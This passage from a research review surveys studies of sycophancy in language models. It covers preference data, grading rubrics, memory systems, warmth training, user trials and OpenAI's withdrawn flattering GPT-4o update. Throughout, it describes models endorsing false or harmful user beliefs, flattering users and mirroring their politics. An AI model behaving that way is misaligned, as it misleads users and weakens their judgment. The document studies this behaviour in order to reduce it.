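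A response counts as undue agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. In one example, a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The sycophantic reply doesn't explicitly endorse the claim, but it mentions "various theories" and calls the science "complex and still debated" without correcting the user. The good reply says that the scientific consensus strongly rejects the link, and offers to explain why or to discuss what is known about autism's causes. Agreeing that vaccines can cause a sore arm would not count as undue agreement, because that claim is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count challenging a valid claim as a separate error.

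The automatic grader is slightly too strict. Its label differed from that of the majority of human raters on 24 of the 299 test items, and each time it marked undue agreement where the majority did not. The rates below may therefore be somewhat high, but the differences between conditions are more reliable because the same grader scored every condition.

### Preference data and grading rubrics

A common explanation for sycophancy is that annotators like responses that agree with them, so preference tuning teaches the model to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three datasets of human choices. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' judgments, Chatbot Arena contains votes from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment is the five-country dataset described earlier.

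| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People preferred more agreeable responses, but only modestly, and often when the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap varied by dataset, from 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

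A modest preference can have a large effect after training. Among the HH-RLHF pairs that differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable response 59 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to that pattern alone would score agreeable responses 0.36 points higher. A chat model trained only to maximise that score would give the agreeable response every time, rather than 59 per cent of the time. Whether this happens in practice depends on how well the reward model can tell valid claims from invalid ones, and on how far the developer tunes the chat model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy the data would produce.

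Bhattacharjee and colleagues did run a training experiment on another possible source of sycophancy, the written rubrics that a language model can use to score responses in place of annotators. They picked 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that their screening suggested might favour sycophantic responses. They then asked Claude Opus to write the rubrics, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong.

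Each value had one rubric that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, Llama 3.2 3B agreed unduly with an average of 39.9 per cent of test messages when trained on the emphasising rubrics, 36.9 per cent when trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9 per cent when trained on a neutral one. The exact gap between the opposed rubrics grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further.

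This effect is small and was found in one small model, for values chosen because they looked risky. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. The problem therefore seems to come from rubrics that define kindness as agreement, and a developer could find those by reading the rubrics.

### Adding a profile to the prompt

Profiles had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each containing a doubtful or false claim, and varied the text before each message.

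| Text before the message | Change in undue agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching user profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

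The matching profile, a single paragraph, raised undue agreement in all 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was almost the same whether the user's mistake would have severe or moderate consequences, which suggests that the models did not become more careful when more was at stake.

The users' attitude also affected how often the models agreed unduly. Without a user profile, the models did so for 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent of messages from users who invited it.

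All the users in this experiment were synthetic. A language model wrote each message for a persona and built it around something in the profile that would make disagreement awkward, such as a user relying on expertise in one field to make claims about another. The matching profile was therefore relevant to the message by design, while another user's profile usually wasn't. Memories of real users are sparser and often irrelevant to the question, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller in ordinary use.

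### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real people's conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 American students took their usual chatbot questions to a GPT 4.1 Mini chatbot that the researchers had set up, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then added each student's conversations, or a memory profile distilled from them, before ten requests for personal advice.

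The requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, forum members had decided that the poster had behaved badly. A response counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
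|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The increases for the first three models show that the effect of profiles doesn't depend on synthetic personas. Most are larger than those in the previous experiment, perhaps because it is easier to avoid criticising someone in a short piece of advice than to endorse a false claim. Their exact sizes are uncertain because the experiment used only ten scenarios and 38 students. GPT 5.1's result shows that a model can receive a profile without becoming more sycophantic, although it already sided with the user in 41 per cent of its responses.

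For three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The prompt containing the profile also told the model to personalise its response, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Some of the conversations' effect may not have depended on information about the user either, since unrelated synthetic conversations raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Llama's results are the least reliable, because long contexts often made it produce nonsense, which the researchers had to exclude.

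Jain and colleagues also measured whether models mirror a user's political views. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, with and without access to the student's conversations. The students rated how similar each explanation was to their own views on a four-point scale, without knowing whether the model had access to their conversations.

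On average, the conversations made no significant difference. But the models differed in how well they could infer a student's politics, and they mirrored students more when they inferred accurately. Explanations scored about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini when the model's description of a student's views was very accurate than when it could infer nothing.

This kind of mirroring doesn't require false statements. A model could accurately describe a tax cut to a conservative and a tax rise to a liberal. A test of accuracy can't detect this, because the model is adapting which facts it selects. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that whether such mirroring is excessive is a value judgment. It seems harmless if a user wants ideas for a campaign speech, but not if they want to know what the options are.

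### Memories that leave out the correction

A summary of a conversation can cause more sycophancy than the conversation itself. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) trace much of this effect to how memory systems decide what to keep. These systems extract short notes from a conversation and insert some of them into later prompts. Suppose the nurse says that the flu vaccine can give people flu, and the model corrects her. The system might save "User is a nurse and believes the flu vaccine can cause flu". The next time she asks about vaccines, the model receives her mistake without the correction.

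Their test, MIST, starts with 598 questions about science, medicine and morality that have an accepted answer. For each one, language models wrote a conversation in which a user expresses a belief that would lead to a wrong answer. The researchers then asked the question again and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

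| What the model received with the question | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Zep, MemOS and Mem0 are commercial memory systems. The first row is not zero because a model's answers vary slightly between runs. Other models showed the same pattern. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer on 1.6 per cent of moral questions when it had the whole conversation and on 40.2 per cent when it had Mem0's notes.

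Bensal and colleagues tested their explanation by changing how the model in the earlier conversation responded to the user's mistake. On moral questions, Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the model had supported the user (43.7 per cent) or criticised the mistake (42.1 per cent), as expected if Mem0's notes left out the model's side of the conversation. Zep keeps more of that side, and its rate was 24.8 per cent when the model had supported the user and 15.7 per cent when it had criticised the mistake. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 per cent, because the user's own words now included the change of mind.

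Extraction doesn't explain the whole effect. When the researchers kept the full conversation but presented it with the wording normally used for memories, the rate on moral questions was 21.4 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent with minimal wording. A list of facts about the user may act as a cue for what kind of answer the model should give.

Memories of a user's correct beliefs also had a large effect. They led models to correct 72 to 87 per cent of their own wrong answers to moral questions, so the models seem to have followed the user's opinion whether it was right or wrong.

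### Over-personalisation

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) treats undue agreement as one of three kinds of over-personalisation. The others are bringing up irrelevant facts about the user and giving repetitive answers to different questions. For instance, a user who often talks about cooking might ask how HTTP differs from HTTPS, two protocols for loading web pages. An answer full of kitchen comparisons would be needlessly personal.

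Hu and colleagues ran 1,700 such tests on six models, with and without memory. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26 to 61 per cent, depending on the model and the memory system. Part of that drop is almost automatic, because a model without memory has no personal facts to misuse and so scores nearly 100 on irrelevance. The scores for resisting false factual claims are more informative. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it.

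The memory systems retrieved notes even when none were relevant to the question. The models then gave those notes more than twice as much attention per token as the question. Better retrieval would solve only part of the problem, because some notes are closely related to a question but shouldn't affect the answer. For example, the nurse's belief about flu vaccines is highly relevant to her next question about them, but retrieving it for that question does harm.

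### Remedies and their cost

Both teams tried to reduce these effects without losing the benefits of memory. They measured those benefits with versions of LoCoMo, a test of whether a system can recall facts from long conversations. Bensal and colleagues made three changes to Mem0:

| Version of Mem0 | Wrong switches, science and medicine | Wrong switches, moral questions | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
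| Standard | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes taken from the model's side as well | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summaries of the conversation instead of notes | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best and slightly improved recall. They were about as short as the notes, so the problem with the notes is what they leave out, not their length. Neither of the two better methods is ready for use. To make Mem0 record the model's side, the researchers had to label everything as coming from the user, and it often recorded the correction as one of the user's beliefs. The summaries had no way to replace old information with new, so contradictions would build up.

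Hu and colleagues tested five methods applied after the system has retrieved its notes. Some tell the model to check whether each note is relevant, and others condense the notes. With GPT-4o-mini, the more effective methods improved the over-personalisation score by up to 20 per cent but lowered recall by up to 8.5 per cent. The methods that preserved recall improved the score by at most 6.7 per cent. None came close to the score of a model without memory.

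The difference between the two sets of results makes sense if the information is already missing when these later methods run. Filtering can remove the nurse's mistaken belief from the prompt, but it can't restore a correction that the system never saved. Filtering may also remove useful information. However, the two teams used different tests of sycophancy, and Bensal and colleagues tried their remedies only on Mem0. Recall also measures only part of what is lost, because it doesn't measure whether people find the personalised answers more helpful.

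A simpler option is to leave the profile out when a question calls for a factual correction, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. Jain and colleagues propose showing users which memories affected a response and letting them turn personalisation down. Neither team tested its proposal. A system could also store style preferences separately from beliefs. The nurse's preference for clinical vocabulary would then apply to every answer, while her opinion about flu vaccines would stay out of the prompt unless she asked about it.

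### Training for warmth

Separating style from beliefs would help only if changing the style doesn't affect factual accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this by making models friendlier. They took 1,617 publicly shared conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's responses in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version.

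The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests, which covered medicine, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and trivia. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 4.9 on trivia and 7.4 on average. That average is for plain questions and is below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) uses the example of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one might answer that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

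The difference between warm and original models depended on what else the user said:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| The user is sad | 11.9 |
| The user states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The user shows deference to the model | 5.2 |

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth was the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

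The most important check trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct and unemotional style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes in error rate ranging from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. The rewriting may have changed more than warmth, for example by making the answers more direct. Even so, the result is hard to explain if training on these conversations was harmful in itself.

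### Is warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the main cause was the training data, not the warmth. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and, unlike the original study, also trained models on the chatbot's responses without rewriting them. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the unchanged responses and 5.9 with the warm ones, across three small models (versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek with about 8 billion parameters) and three of the original tests (medicine, misconceptions and trivia).

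Shi and colleagues blame the models' worse performance on the mismatch between long, casual conversations and tests made up of single factual questions. Learning to imitate an older chatbot's answers could also have made the models worse.

Both studies may be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold comparison on Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, all much larger than the models in the reply. Their smallest model was also the only one to lose general knowledge, which suggests that small models are easier to damage with any further training. For larger models, the cold comparison is still the best evidence, and it points to warmth as the cause. Training a large model on the unchanged responses would help settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

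In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used training examples closer to the tests and matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when the user was wrong, and warm for emotional support. Accuracy fell much less than in the first experiment, whether the tone was matched to the task or warm throughout. On a test of honesty under pressure, scores still fell by 9 to 23 points in the three models with uniform warmth. With matched tone, they fell by 8 and 6 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third. On common misconceptions, however, uniform warmth did as well as matched tone or better.

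The effect of emotion is also less clear than the first study suggests. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to factual questions, honesty improved in all six model versions they tested, but medical reasoning got worse in five. The original Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes referred distressed users to crisis services without answering their question.

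Together, the studies suggest that it is risky to change a model's tone and assume its accuracy will stay the same. Bounded personalisation relies on this assumption. In the warmth study, the rewritten examples were supposed to keep the same facts, yet the models trained on them gave different facts in answers to new questions. The assumption held for the cold models and some of the task-matched ones, but a developer has to check it for each style. General knowledge tests are not enough, because most of the warm models passed them. The checks should include users who are upset or mistaken.

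Setting a tone through the prompt takes fewer resources than retraining and generally did less damage. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses from a warm prompt than from retraining, though the losses still reached 14 points for Qwen 32B when the user stated a wrong belief. Shi and colleagues found that a prompt asking for warmth everywhere lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73 to 62 per cent. A prompt asking for warmth only in response to emotional content gave the best trivia score of the eight they tried. None of the prompts eliminated sycophancy. Even under the best one, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user 89 per cent of the time on a test that forces a choice between agreeing with the user and not.

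## Surveys and trials: what people want and what tailoring does to them

Most of the tests so far scored what models write. This section covers whether people want an assistant to tailor its answers and how tailored answers affect their judgment.

### Stated wishes

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, use six survey questions about how far chatbots should personalise their responses. The questions come from a forum that Meta ran with Stanford University in October 2023, and Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report the original answers. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed proposals in small groups and questioned experts. These are the shares in favour afterwards:

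| What chatbots should do | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 30% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| Use them if the user is informed | 78% | 74% | 84% | 75% |
| Use them if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 83% | 81% | 88% | 78% |
| Use other data, such as online activity | 65% | 32% | 59% | 43% |
| Use such data with the user's permission | 83% | 58% | 80% | 71% |
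| Prioritise standardised responses that use no personal data | 61% | 57% | 57% | 65% |

Informing users raised support for using their conversations by 40 to 50 points in every country, while letting them see and delete past conversations added only 3 to 7 more. Support for using conversations without notice fell by 7 to 11 points over the weekend, so discussion seems to have made people warier of it.

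In the last two rows, 71 per cent of US respondents favoured using online activity with permission and 65 per cent favoured prioritising standardised responses, so at least 35 per cent must have favoured both, although the two look contradictory. They may have wanted standard answers by default and personalisation for those who ask for it. Chang and colleagues interpret the results similarly. Between 69 and 75 per cent in each country also thought users should control how predictable a chatbot is, which a preset could let them do.

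Only about 9 per cent of the people in the initial survey took part in the forum, and they may have been unusually interested in technology. The forum also took place six months before ChatGPT had memory, so many participants were judging a feature they had never used.

Opinions on these questions can also shift quickly. Hewitt and colleagues asked 4,088 Americans for their views before and after a conversation of about ten minutes with one of six models. Individual answers to questions about chatbots moved by an average of 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that movement occurs because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. But average opinion tended to move in the same direction as at the forum, which did not happen among people who had talked to a model about travel.

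The evidence on tone is thinner. In 2023, about three-quarters of participants in each country wanted chatbots meant for information to be consistent and predictable rather than edgy. A second forum on AI, in October 2024, involved 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that they supported memory with transparency and user controls, and wanted assistants to ask clarifying questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* adds that they favoured human-like assistants that respond to emotional cues. Neither summary gives percentages, and Meta has a commercial interest in personalised assistants.

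People can want control without using it. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of June 2026, 53 per cent of respondents didn't know, or weren't sure, that AI companies use conversations for training. People who don't know this have little reason to look for a setting that stops it. The survey covered 1,944 American adults. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, reported the results unweighted. The figure measures awareness, and the share of people who change a default could be far below the 47 per cent who knew their conversations could be used for training.

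### Advice that people like

People also reward things they don't say they want. PRISM's participants rated factuality as very important but tended to score sycophantic answers higher. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both the appeal of such answers and their effect on users.

The researchers first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight turns.

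| Effect of sycophancy (points on a 7-point scale) | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

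Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those given non-sycophantic advice, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those given sycophantic advice. Sycophancy also increased trust in the adviser's ability and integrity.

A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Neither did telling them that the advice came from a human, although they rated supposedly human advice more highly. This gives some support to bounded personalisation, because tone did little harm when the researchers controlled the content. In the warmth-training study, models made more errors because changing their tone also changed what they told people.

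Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so they can't say how much of the difference came from endorsement and how much from criticism. They found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody had independently judged who was in the wrong, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise.

The preference for sycophantic advice was modest. The confidence interval for the quality rating in the live chats implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings were roughly normally distributed, then about 59 per cent of the time a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic model would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the other model. That preference is about as strong as the one for agreeable responses in HH-RLHF, and training could amplify it in the same way.

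### Who checks the answer

A sycophantic or mistaken answer does less harm if the user checks it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether a warm tone affects users' decision to check. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants randomly assigned to the warm chatbot saw the same answers rewritten with praise, emotional language and emojis. Everyone could question the chatbot further, search the web or consult another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

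The table converts the trial's estimates into odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that warmth made no difference.

| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.05 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 1.93 | 0.057 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.347 |
| Answered correctly overall | 1.20 | 0.225 |
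| Sent the chatbot a message | 0.49 | 0.388 |
| Opened another AI source | 1.27 | 0.751 |
| Opened a non-AI website | 0.55 | 0.502 |

If someone had a 40 per cent chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, an odds ratio of 2.05 would raise that chance to 58 per cent with the warm one. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.08 to 3.9, and this was the only one of the seven results that was statistically significant. Warmth had nearly the same estimated effect when the chatbot was right, so it may make people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers in general, rather than specifically worse at noticing mistakes.

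People could agree more with wrong answers without becoming measurably less accurate because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The estimates for accuracy and checking are also imprecise. The data are consistent with warmth cutting the odds of opening a non-AI website to a tenth or tripling them. The trial found no evidence that warmth discourages checking, but it can't rule out a large effect.

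Checking depended much more on the person. Eighty-two participants opened non-AI websites for all six questions, and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Developers therefore can't rely on users to catch errors, especially if a warm model makes more of them.

### Does knowing the person make a model more persuasive?

Persuasion trials seem to give conflicting results on the effect of personal information. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people had short debates with a human or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent had sociodemographic information about the participant. Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81 per cent higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. This means that when the two weren't equally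 persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time.

That comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference, but the *Author Correction* (2026) traces this to a calculation error. Personal information raised the odds by an estimated 49 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 3 per cent decrease to a 128 per cent increase (P = 0.07). The trial suggests that personalisation might help but doesn't establish that it does.

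Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with models told to persuade them. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. The simplest added the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it to the prompt. The other two also used facts such as age and party affiliation, either to fine-tune the model or to train a reward model that picked the most persuasive reply.

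| | Salvi and colleagues, as corrected | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900 in twelve conditions | 76,977 in three experiments |
| Setting | Short debate | Conversation of two to ten turns |
| Personal information | Sociodemographic facts | Opinions and reasons, with demographics and politics in two methods |
| Outcome | Odds of greater agreement | Agreement on a 100-point scale |
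| Effect of personalisation | +49% (−3% to +128%) | +0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |

Personalisation helped in the larger trial, but no personalisation method added as much as 1 point in any experiment. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, about twenty times the 0.43 points gained from personalisation. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect to 10.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

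The difference in the trials' size explains much of their apparent conflict. The debate trial's estimate was so uncertain that personal information would have had to raise the odds by about 53 per cent to reach significance, so the trial could miss a moderate benefit and could easily overestimate a small one. The two trials' outcomes are on different scales, so their estimates can't be compared directly. The setting may matter too, because conversations in the larger trial averaged seven turns, which gave even a model without a profile a chance to learn the participant's reasons and answer them.

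*Personalized to Persuade*, discussed below, describes another case where the comparison group mattered. In three experiments by another team, every participant talked to a personalised chatbot, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. When a fourth experiment added a group without personalisation, personalisation made no significant difference.

The kind of personal information used may matter as well. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when they matched the recipient's psychological profile, across several experiments with 1,788 people in total. By contrast, the review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 tailored political messages using up to nine personal attributes and did no better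 on average than with a good generic message. People may not care much about the demographic facts in a profile, and if they don't, there is little reason to expect messages built on those facts to persuade them.

Most everyday questions aren't political, and users often start without an opinion. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) created such a situation for 407 people, who read about a fictional city's flood barrier and decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended to address the barrier's risks. A chatbot based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same set of arguments for everyone. Its tone was warm or neutral, and it either explained the arguments plainly or used analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

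The neutral chatbot with plain explanations reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring or warmth alone made the chatbot less persuasive, but combining them made it about as persuasive as the neutral version. The tailored chatbot told users it would base its explanations on their background, which may have seemed forced. In every condition, most people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and the share who did so did not detectably differ between conditions.

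A model can therefore change people's minds without having a profile of them. Keeping personal data from an assistant may protect privacy, but on this evidence it would do little to limit persuasion. A model tuned to average preferences needs safeguards against misleading users, just as an adaptive one does.

### Understanding an explanation

Tailoring has a clearer purpose when someone wants to learn, but neither the follow-up to *ExPerT* nor FSPO's human test measured what people learned.

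People can be more satisfied with a tool without performing better. *The Decision to Verify* cites an experiment with 24 search tasks in which people were more satisfied with Bing Chat than with Bing's ordinary search engine, and felt more successful, but performed no better. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review by Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), describes a similar "confidence gap", in which using a chatbot raises people's confidence in their own ability without raising their skill to match. An explanation that feels easy could have the same effect.

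A direct test would randomly assign beginners and experts to a basic or an advanced explanation of the same subject, then ask them to solve a problem not in the explanation. If matching helps, beginners should do better with the basic version and experts with the advanced one. Another group could choose their own version, which would show whether letting users pick a preset works as well as having researchers match them. Testing everyone again some weeks later would separate learning from short-term recall.

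The test would also have to cover anything the basic version leaves out, such as the warning about severe allergic reactions. Comparing only the material both versions share would make the basic version look better than it is.

### Ratings as a training target

Developers train on immediate ratings and choices because they are cheap and quick to collect. But they record how a response seemed before the user acted on it. In the advice experiments, people gave higher ratings to the responses that made them less willing to repair a relationship.

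Adapting to each person doesn't solve this problem, but it changes who gets flattered. Suppose flattery raises a response's rating by 1 point for users who enjoy it and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else.

| Share of users who enjoy flattery | Average effect on ratings | Average-preference model flatters | Adaptive model flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.2 | Everyone | 60% of users |
| 30% | −0.4 | Nobody | 30% of users |

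In the first case, adapting to each user spares the 40 per cent who dislike flattery from receiving it. In the second, it introduces flattery that the shared model had learned to avoid. In both cases, the adapted model flatters exactly the users who enjoy flattery, whether or not it is good for them.

Asking users to rate honesty or fairness might not help. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. Some people notice the flattery and enjoy it anyway. In *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying* (2026), the journalist Becca Caddy quotes one reaction: "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits".

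Ratings are also a poor guide to how much a model influences people. The six models in *DeliberationBench* received quite different ratings for accuracy, persuasiveness and enjoyment, with GPT-5 among the lowest on most of these. But the researchers found no reliable difference in how the models changed participants' views. Ghosh and colleagues also cite evidence that users rate ordinary helpful conversations lower than ones that risk moving them towards false beliefs or actions contrary to their own values.

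Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers train for long-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. For example, a developer could ask users a week later whether the advice had worked. This would still miss some harm, because a person who never apologised can't know what an apology would have achieved. For factual questions, checking the answer against reliable evidence is better than asking for another rating.

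### What a single session misses

Effects measured straight after a conversation may not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate change in opinion remained. Measuring only the immediate change would therefore have given a figure more than twice as large as the effect a month later. It could also understate the effect of an assistant that people use every day, if later conversations reinforce the first.

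The advice experiments measured participants' intentions and a message they wrote, so they don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered. Participants said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic model, which could expose them to more bad advice, but they might also tire of constant praise or discover that the advice was poor. A trial that assigns people to one chatbot for one conversation prevents them from switching and leaves little time for trust to change with experience.

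An adaptive model may have little information about someone in their first conversation and a detailed but outdated profile a year later. A fair comparison with a shared model and with presets would therefore require randomly assigning people to each for several months. Researchers would need to record errors, decisions and learning as well as satisfaction, and how often people changed a preset or corrected their profile.

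## Deployed assistants: from one default style to presets the user selects

In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence over ChatGPT's training, and the resulting model was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

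OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them 0 and 1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.8 to 0.52. With equal weights, it loses by 0.5 to 0.7, although both signals' scores are unchanged.

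OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good. In a small A/B test, where some users got the new model and others kept the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it favoured a flattering model for much the same reason the training had. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results look good.

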